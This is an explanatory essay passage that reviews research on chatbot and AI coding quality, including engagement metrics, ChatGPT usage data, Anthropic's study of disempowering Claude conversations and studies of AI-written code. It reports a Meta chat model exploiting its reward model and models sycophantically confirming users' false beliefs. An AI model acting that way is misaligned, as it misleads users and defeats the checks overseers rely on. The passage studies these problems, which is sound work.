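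Nie and colleagues found sycophancy in one of their training signals. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chat model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a reward model trained on these ratings learned to score flattery highly. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings well from the type of conversation, regardless of the quality of the reply. For these reasons, the researchers did not train the chat model directly on users' ratings and used the ratings only to help select training examples.

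This process caught a problem with Version 12 because engagement fell. Its replies had a 70.7% win rate against the previous version's when scored by the reward model, well above the usual range, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The chat model had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Meta then set a limit on how high the win rate could go. The process would not have caught a version that harmed users while increasing engagement.

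Week-long A/B tests also limit how many versions a company can try. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta built to predict engagement before any user sees a new version. A classifier trained on past conversations estimates how likely a reply is to bring the user back for a new session within six hours. Meta runs each candidate model on 4,832 fixed test cases and averages the classifier's estimates. A formula then combines this average with three other features of the candidate to predict how engagement would change over a week.

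Li and colleagues checked the system against 489 comparisons from 27 A/B tests. The most demanding check used 113 comparisons from eight tests that ran after they had settled on the formula. The system predicted a clear rise or fall in engagement for 75 of these. It was right in 58, and in the other 17 the A/B test found no significant change.

The six-hour classifier did much worse on its own. It got the direction wrong 31 times, always when the two models were in different capability tiers. In those comparisons, the model whose replies seemed more likely to bring people back within hours had lower engagement over the week. Perhaps weaker answers bring people back sooner because they leave the task unfinished. But the classifier may also have been less accurate on replies that differed from its training data, and Li and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

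They warn that the target they predict does not measure users' welfare. Optimizing a system for it can reward needlessly long interactions, and a return within six hours counts the same whether the last answer helped or failed. They recommend using the predictions only to choose which candidates to A/B test, and basing the launch decision on the test results and human review.

That restriction is sensible, but when engagement is easy to predict, a company can compare more candidate models and so select more strongly for whatever raises predicted engagement. Suppose a model's predicted engagement is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, and that these vary independently and by equal amounts among candidates. If the company picks the best of five, the winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness and flattery. If it picks the best of 100, both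 figures rise to about 1.8. A company that screens more candidates will get a more useful model, but it will also need better tests for flattery.

### When engagement tracks value

Engagement can indicate quality, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model to work out when it does. They compare an online platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest eats. To isolate this problem, the model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy.

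In the model, a user has two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective, and looks at a series of items such as posts or videos. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. Otherwise, all later items are worth nothing to it. With probability *p*, an item triggers the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective side can choose to leave only after an item that doesn't trigger the impulsive side. It also decides whether to visit the platform, knowing that it may get stuck there.

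Provided that the visit is worth making, these assumptions give

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The first term in the session length is the number of items the user wanted, and the second is the number seen on impulse after that. If *p* is zero, the user sees only wanted items, and a longer session means a happier user. If *p* is above zero, a session may be longer because the user wanted more items or because they saw more on impulse. The table gives invented examples with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

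| Version | p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| More useful | 0.5 | 0.923 | 13 | 1 | 14 | +5.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third versions both lengthen sessions by 27%, so an A/B test based on session length would rate them equally, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes three quarters of the benefit. With the fourth version, the user's reflective side would realise that visits do more harm than good and stop making them. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people sometimes delete an account they had been using for hours a day. Until then, each step towards compulsion improves the company's engagement metrics.

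Session length can also stay the same when quality improves. If every item becomes more valuable, so that *v* rises from 1.5 to 2, the original version's net value more than doubles, from 4 to 9. Its sessions still last 11 items, because in this model their length depends only on *p* and *q*.

The model partly supports OpenAI's argument about returning users. The reflective side decides whether to visit, so a person who keeps coming back must expect to benefit. This is also why Kohavi's sessions per user was a better measure for Bing than queries. But this reasoning holds only if people decide to visit deliberately. If someone opens a chatbot out of habit or anxiety, the impulsive side makes that decision too, and a return visit is no better evidence of benefit than a long session. A return after a month away is more likely to be deliberate than one within six hours.

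Engagement should therefore best reflect how much users benefit when they come with a definite task, can soon tell whether the answer worked, and suffer the consequences themselves if it didn't. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula will notice if it gives an error, and will go elsewhere if this keeps happening. But someone who asks whether to confront her sister may never find out how things would have gone with better advice.

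Companies could use their usage data to test how far engagement follows quality in different kinds of use. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes a method that relies on updates improving some skills more than others. If a new version is much better at coding but only slightly better at fiction, people who already used the model mainly for coding get a bigger improvement than people who wrote stories. If quality drives engagement, the coders' use should rise more. In simulated data on 100,000 users, the method recovered 81% to 88% of an effect built into the data. A simulation can't show how real people respond, though, and coders' use might be growing faster for other reasons.

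The two-sided model also suggests an experiment. Suppose an app paused after every item to ask whether the user wanted to continue, and the reflective side always made that decision. Sessions with the more useful version in the table would shorten from 14 items to 13, while sessions with the more compulsive one would drop to 10. Real reminders are easy to dismiss, so the difference between the versions would be smaller, but a company that already shows break reminders could test for it.

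A pause would do little to reveal sycophancy, however. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as fair and objective, so they might well choose to continue after careful thought. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what users prefer on reflection as their real interests, but that assumption fails when the conversation has distorted their judgment. To detect this harm, a company would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the user and her sister are still speaking a month later.

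## What conversation data show about the mix of use and the rate of harm

AI companies rarely learn what happens after a conversation ends, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about the conversations themselves. OpenAI's data cover what people ask ChatGPT and how satisfied they seem with the answers. Anthropic has measured how often conversations with Claude could distort a user's beliefs or decisions.

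### Less work, more of everything else

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals, its data on how people use ChatGPT's individual plans. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all 24 spreadsheets in the release. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Writing's share fell by more than a third, and the share of technical help, which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell by two thirds.

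| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Information seeking, self-expression and other | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that information seeking makes up about one message in five, about the same share as writing. The fifth row, roughly 16%, is what remains after subtracting the four rows above it, and it covers self-expression and messages that fit no topic.

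Deming (2025), in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, reports that work messages to ChatGPT grew 3.4-fold in the year from June 2024, while non-work messages grew eightfold. Total messages rose almost sixfold, so even technical help grew in absolute terms. Deming, a co-author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, adds that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within cohorts. Most of that growth therefore came from existing users asking ChatGPT about more of their lives, not from new users with different interests.

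Changes in users' ages don't explain the shift either. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of the same research, only about 23% of messages from users under 26 concerned work, and the share of work messages was falling in every age group. Since July 2024, the share of messages sent by adults under 25 has fallen from 39.3% to 30.6%. An older user base should, if anything, have raised the share of work messages.

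Signals omits company accounts and Codex, so some of the work may have moved to those products. If an engineer starts writing her code in Codex but still asks ChatGPT for recipes, the non-work share in Signals goes up, even though she uses AI for work as much as before. The figures are therefore good evidence about consumer ChatGPT but weak evidence about AI use in general. They also leave out anyone who is under 18, has deleted their account or has opted out of having their conversations used for training. Many people worry most about chatbots when teenagers use them, and some of those who deleted their accounts may have done so after a bad experience.

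A language model sorts the messages using written instructions, and nobody at OpenAI reads the messages. The model gives each message one of 23 labels, using the preceding messages as context, and OpenAI groups the labels into seven topics. Following a separate instruction, the model also judges whether the message is likely to be part of someone's work. OpenAI now samples a million messages a month, up from 100,000 in the first version, and adds random noise to protect privacy. The noise hardly affects the worldwide shares in samples this large, though it can matter for small groups.

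The old and new figures cannot be combined into one series. *How People Use ChatGPT* put non-work use at 73% in June 2025, but the Signals series, which OpenAI restated when it enlarged the sample, reaches only 67.8% in September 2026. The difference may come entirely from the restatement, so it does not show that ChatGPT has become more of a work tool since mid-2025. Southern likewise notes that the rise in information seeking is smaller than earlier data had suggested.

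### Non-work use and risky use

A falling share of work messages does not by itself mean that risk is rising, because the non-work category does not measure risk. In OpenAI's instructions for the work classifier, published with the first version of the data, the example of a work message is a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources, and the example of a non-work message is a question about whether ice reduces pimples. A badly judged complaint could lead to someone losing their job, while bad advice about ice is unlikely to do much harm.

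The topics don't match levels of risk either. Practical guidance includes questions about chest pain as well as tips for tiling a bathroom. Self-expression includes greetings, role-play and talk about relationships. A request for ChatGPT to write a message ending an engagement would probably count as writing, the topic whose share has fallen most in percentage points. Of the declines in the table, the one in technical help most plausibly raises average risk, because Anthropic's researchers found low rates of potential harm in conversations about software.

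Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* classifies 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations using 28 subjects, some of which are closer to risk classes. The conversations came from 65,689 American adults who agreed to share them between July 2025 and June 2026. Health and medicine was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten, rising to about one in eight at 5 and 6 in the morning. People who volunteer their conversations for research may have less to hide, so the true share of sensitive subjects could be higher. A single year of data also can't show whether use for health has been growing over the longer period that Signals covers.

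### Advertising and the mix of plans

ChatGPT shows advertisements only to people on its Free and Go plans, which are also the plans used least for work. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about three quarters of messages on Free and 57.6% of those on Go had nothing to do with work. Across all plans, the share was 67.8%, which is closer to the Free figure than to the Go figure, so free accounts must send well over half of all messages.

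This gives OpenAI a financial reason to welcome growth in personal use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* made this point in February 2026, comparing ChatGPT with social media. But Axios also reported that people who used ChatGPT for work on their own accounts often persuaded their employers to buy the more expensive company version, and that fewer such users could mean fewer contracts.

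Advertising is unlikely to have caused the shift away from work. The shift was steady from July 2024 to December 2025, and OpenAI was still only testing advertisements in February 2026. Advertising does change how the company profits from the mix. A subscriber who talks to ChatGPT for an extra hour brings in no extra money, but a free user who does the same may see more advertisements. If OpenAI judged new versions by advertising revenue, it would give the most weight to the plans whose users bring the fewest work tasks. The Signals data don't show whether it does this.

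### Users seem more satisfied

*How People Use ChatGPT* also estimated whether users liked the answers they got. A classifier labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025, so the share of bad exchanges, excluding unknowns, fell from about 25% to less than 20%.

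This is evidence against the kind of decline that users would notice. If ChatGPT had been misunderstanding people more often or giving more obviously wrong answers, users would have complained and the ratio would have fallen. The changing mix of topics probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Technical help, which users rated poorly, fell by about 7 percentage points as a share of use in the year to mid-2025, but multimedia, which they rated even lower, was growing quickly.

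The ratio of good to bad exchanges can miss mistakes that users don't notice. Solveo gives a ratio of 1.7 for multimedia, 2.7 for technical help and more than 7 for self-expression. Users were least happy with pictures and code, which they can check at once, and happiest with self-expression, where they are probably least able to notice a mistake. Self-expression was only 2.4% of messages, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025), so it had little influence on the overall ratio.

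Requests for information or advice show a similar pattern. They got better ratings than requests to carry out a task, both from the classifier and from users directly, according to the researchers quoted in National Review. ChatGPT may be better at giving advice than at carrying out tasks, but bad advice also takes longer to notice, so the ratings may miss some of it.

The classifier is also imprecise. Its labels correlated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports, but agreed only marginally with human readers' judgments. The method needs a next message to score an answer, so it can't score the last answer in a conversation or distinguish a user who gives up from one who leaves with what he needed.

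### Potential harm in conversations with Claude

Measuring harm that users don't complain about requires looking for it directly. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms the user's suspicion that the government is plotting against them. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user lets Claude decide moral questions, such as whether they are a good person. It has action distortion potential if the user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking what to text a girlfriend and sending the answer word for word.

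A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. Sharma and colleagues compared these grades with human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the model could grade a conversation mild or severe when people graded it moderate and still be within one level. The grades are better suited to comparing groups of conversations than to estimating an exact rate.

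| Finding | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Severe value judgment and action distortion potential were rarer than severe reality distortion potential, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Vulnerability means that the user was already in serious trouble that Claude didn't cause, such as a mental health crisis or an abusive relationship, and so might be easier to mislead.

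The last two rows come closest to actual harm. Some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy and then ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then came back and said they had regretted it instantly. These rates are probably too low, because they include only people who revealed what had happened in the same conversation. Most of those who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

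Claude created false beliefs mostly by agreeing too readily with what the user already suspected, or by claiming to know things that nobody could, such as what an absent person was thinking. It seldom did so by inventing facts. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Distortion of moral judgments and personal decisions tended to stay at the same level while the user kept asking for verdicts or scripts.

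Deming notes that many people use ChatGPT in one never-ending conversation that jumps between topics. If people began to use Claude this way, the rate of harm per conversation could rise simply because conversations were longer.

### Rates by topic

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, at about 8%. Society and culture had a rate of roughly 5%, as did health and wellness. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%.

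People use ChatGPT much less for programming than Claude, so if ChatGPT had Claude's rate in every topic, its average would probably be higher than Claude's. Technical help's share of ChatGPT messages fell by 8.9 percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026. If conversations about relationships had replaced all of that share, then at Claude's rates of 8% for relationships and about 1% for technical help, ChatGPT's average would have risen by roughly 0.6 points. The actual effect was probably smaller, because a good part of the growth was in making pictures and looking things up. ChatGPT's rates may also be quite different from Claude's, since models differ in how readily they agree with people and attract different users.

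Risk depends on the user as well as the topic. Sharma and colleagues also graded how much users treated Claude as an authority, how attached to it and dependent on it they were, and how vulnerable they were. Disempowerment potential and signs that users had acted on it generally became more common as any of these became more severe. A question about a rash carries more risk from someone who trusts Claude above any doctor than from someone who will see a doctor anyway. If users who trust Claude this much became more common, a breakdown by topic alone would count the resulting increase in risk as a rate effect.

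### The rise in rated conversations

A sample from one week can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore studied earlier months using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. They applied the same classifier to every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the results.

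The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period but stayed below 10%. The sharpest rise came around June 2025. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted also became more common that summer, then fell towards the end of the year.

Both parts of the earlier decomposition contributed to the rise. The six topics with the highest rates all gained share, which is a mix effect, but the rates within those topics also rose, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase. Of all the published evidence, this comes closest to showing what a hidden decline in quality would look like.

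In the riskiest topics, the rate also tended to be higher in months when the topic was more popular. Sharma and colleagues warn that this comparison can't establish what users prefer. People may be drawn to conversations of this kind, but two series that both rise for a year will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

The main difficulty is that people choose which conversations to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 400 of them because Claude failed at a task, and 30 of the other 600 have disempowerment potential. The rate is 3%. A year later Claude fails half as often, so users rate 200 failed tasks instead of 400. If there are again 30 conversations with disempowerment potential, they are now 30 out of 800, and the rate has risen to 3.75% only because Claude got better at tasks. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. It could also explain some of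 the rise within topics, because Claude presumably fails less often now at questions about health or relationships.

Sharma and colleagues consider several other causes. Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out in May 2025, shortly before the sharpest increase, and either could have been more likely to agree with users. But the rise took several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any single cause, and could not do so from their data.

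Some of these explanations matter less for monitoring than they seem to. If vulnerable people had started to use Claude more, the average conversation would have become riskier even with an unchanged model, and Anthropic would need to know. Users would not have been affected if the same people had only started to click the thumbs-up button. Only a series based on a random sample of all conversations could distinguish these two cases.

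### Ratings and training

A company might not notice such a rise, because users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. This was true of all three forms and consistent across topics, so the pattern can't be explained just by people rating some topics, such as relationships, more generously than others.

Among users who seemed to have actually been harmed, those who had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs gave much lower ratings than average. Those who had adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average. Someone who has sent a disastrous message can tell that something went wrong, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks Claude was right. Thumbs ratings may therefore catch some bad advice that users later regret, while rewarding a model for misleading them.

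Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, the kind of reward model Meta used. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. They then drew samples of increasing size from these answers and picked the one in each sample that the preference model scored highest. Picking from a larger sample selects more strongly for whatever the preference model favours.

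The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since a model that had fully learned those preferences should have picked disempowering answers more and more often. It is also disappointing, because a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness could have filtered them out. The prompts were artificial and the program that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed small effects in either direction. The results suggest that this part of Anthropic's training was neither making the problem much worse nor solving it.

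### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 figures, described earlier, cover rarer and more serious situations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so the figures imply that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts or plans.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that fewer answers fell short of its standards after it updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from mental health clinicians. Such answers became about 65% less common in conversations involving psychosis or mania and in those involving suicide, and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer unsatisfactory answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

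A reduction of this size could outweigh a large shift in use. If poor answers become 65% less common in conversations about suicide, the share of all conversations that are about suicide would have to nearly triple to bring the overall rate of poor answers back to its earlier level. With an 80% reduction, that share would have to grow fivefold. Even a 39% reduction, the clinicians' lowest figure, would offset a rise of more than 60% in that share. In this area, the evidence points to better quality, at least compared with the models OpenAI replaced.

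Those models are a weak baseline, however. GPT-4o had gone through the sycophantic updates of early 2025, so part of the improvement may have undone recent damage. The figures compare answers, and a better answer does not necessarily lead to a better outcome for the user. OpenAI also set the standards for the 65% to 80% estimate and did the measuring. The clinicians' review is a useful check, but the clinicians often disagreed about individual answers. The estimates of how many users are in distress cover a single period. Without a second estimate made the same way, nobody outside the company can tell whether the share is growing.

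### Heavy users

OpenAI found that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. If heavy use itself causes harm, this growth would lower average quality even if the mix of topics and the model stayed the same. Several studies have found that the heaviest users are worse off, but showing that the chatbot is the reason is much harder.

The month-long trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mentioned in the previous section, is the best-known example. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum, so the findings about heavy use are observational, while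 those about voices and topics are experimental.

In the randomised part of the trial, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. This suggests that personal topics are not always the riskier ones. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with every small task may come to rely on it as much as someone who confides in it.

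In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and examined conversations that 244 of them donated. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the app for companionship, and those who did so had lower well-being. The association was stronger among people who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it can't show whether the app made people unhappy or unhappy people turned to the app. The finding about people with few friends suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least some of the association.

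A study of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, found no such relationship. The number of messages people sent predicted none of the measured outcomes. That could be because Ash is meant to help people with their problems, while Character.AI is meant to entertain them. Message count may also be too crude a measure, since it doesn't distinguish fifty messages during one bad night from fifty spread over a month.

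Experiments that control how people use a chatbot are more informative. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use. Neither found clear long-term benefits for psychological or social health, but a lack of benefit is not evidence of harm.

The risk from heavy use also depends on how that use is distributed among users. Suppose the average user goes from sending 20 messages a week to 30. An extra ten messages from everyone would probably matter little to anyone. But if 5% of users account for the whole increase, each of them sends 200 more messages a week, and they may be the people with the fewest others to talk to. Signals reports the topics of messages but not how messages are spread among users, so we can't tell from it which case applies.

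### Has average quality fallen?

It is unknown whether there has been a decline across consumer chatbots as a whole. The evidence for one comes mainly from one company's rated conversations over about a year, and a change in who rates conversations could explain some or all of the rise.

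## Whether AI coding tools raise output at the expense of quality

Researchers can check how AI-written code changes held up because software projects, unlike most chatbot conversations, leave a record of what happened afterwards. Programmers save each change as a *commit* and usually bundle commits into a *pull request*, which colleagues review before merging it into the main code. If a change causes trouble, the later fix or *revert* (a new change that undoes the original) is recorded too.

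Anthropic reports that the share of projects with active coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### A burst of speed and lasting complexity

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. The result is the effect of Cursor if both groups would have changed in the same way without it, which is plausible because their trends were similar before adoption.

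In the first month, adopters added almost four times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after the second month. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, and of 42% in code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow.

These are totals, which rise as a project grows. When the researchers adjusted for each project's growth in size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The extra warnings therefore came mainly from writing more code, while at least some of the extra complexity reflects a decline in average quality.

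More complex code also seemed to slow later work, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. They think many developers simply became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still adjusting its settings.

Warnings and complexity are not counts of actual defects, and half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. The tools also date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and results about AI coding go out of date quickly. *What AI code costs you after it is written* (Vonk, 2026) describes two experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer models,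 developers from the original group were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them very weak evidence because of selection effects. The first experiment is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### More code than finished software

Lines of code are a poor measure of output because much of the extra code never ends up in a product that anyone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

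Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest number of users. The additional apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

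Human review seems to be one of the main bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 companies up to March 2026, covering GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

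The revisions suggest that the code reaching reviewers had become worse, or at least harder to approve. But they show that reviewers were catching problems before release. At these companies, much of the harm from lower quality may have been lost time, which is easier to notice than a hidden defect.

### A company that doubled its output

A company can also relieve the bottleneck by reviewing less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

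| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company met its target in the tenth month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, removed company-wide trends, and attributed an increase of about 46% to the tools. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

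The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. These figures imply that pull requests with a reviewer's written comment rose by about two thirds and those that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People did more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of that spending replaced spending on Cursor, which the company was phasing out. Even so, Anthropic's revenue from this customer would have greatly overstated the growth in what the company's developers produced.

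### Defects after merging

Reverts increased more slowly than pull requests, so the share of changes that developers reverted fell slightly. That share should have risen if less careful review had let many more bad changes through. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out a gradual decline.

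They also found that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This result is harder to interpret because developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. Developers may also prefer a fix to a revert when the fix takes an agent a few minutes, and the revert rate would then leave out defects it once included.

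Studies of public code disagree about whether AI-written changes need more repairs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, and found slightly fewer such commits in agents' pull requests than in people's. By contrast, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits with AI code were slightly more likely to need a follow-up fix and took longer to stabilise, even though they were smaller.

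The disagreement may arise because researchers look for agents' work in different places and so sample different tools and tasks. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories (projects' stored code and history) for traces of agents up to April 2026. They found that a search of pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters that show up in commits, while a search of commits misses almost everyone who uses OpenAI's Codex. Agents' pull requests also tend to add features, while their commits tend to do maintenance.

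For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after each of 302,600 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, using repository data up to March 2026. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Most of the 484,366 problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Of the problems the researchers tracked, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code.

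These figures don't show that AI writes worse code, because there is no comparison group of human commits. The 22.7% also combines problems of very different ages, and rapid growth makes that figure look worse because nobody has had much time to fix the newest ones.

Growth makes a defect rate look lower than it is, just as it does a bank's default rate, because a merged change, like a new loan, counts at once while its defects appear later. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Copilot replaced a number in Intel's librealsense software with a named constant that it never defined. The code failed when it ran, and a maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later. A check that stopped after two weeks, like the one at the company with the doubling target, would have missed the defect.

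The longer defects take to surface, the more of them growth hides. The company's pull requests grew by about 9% a month. If every defect surfaced a month after merging, dividing this month's defects by this month's changes would understate the true rate by about 8%. If defects took a year to surface, it would understate the rate by more than 60%. Growth therefore hides few of the defects that crash a program on the first day, but it could hide most of the problems caused by code that nobody can understand when it needs changing a year later. Companies could avoid this distortion by plotting vintage curves for the changes merged in each month.

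Reverts and bug fixes also cover only some kinds of problem. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) identifies 87 types of quality problem in AI-written code, many of which go beyond functional bugs, using developers' commits, their conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews. It doesn't measure how often these problems occur, because it depends on developers noticing them and attributing them to AI.

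### Delegated work that nobody reads closely

People can supervise an agent while it works as well as review its code afterwards. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, such as running a command or editing a file. Reading each request carefully takes time and rarely seems to achieve anything, because most requests are harmless. Users can instead approve requests without reading them or let the agent proceed without asking.

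Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to intervening when something went wrong. That is reasonable, but although an interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, it doesn't show that anyone read the finished code. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

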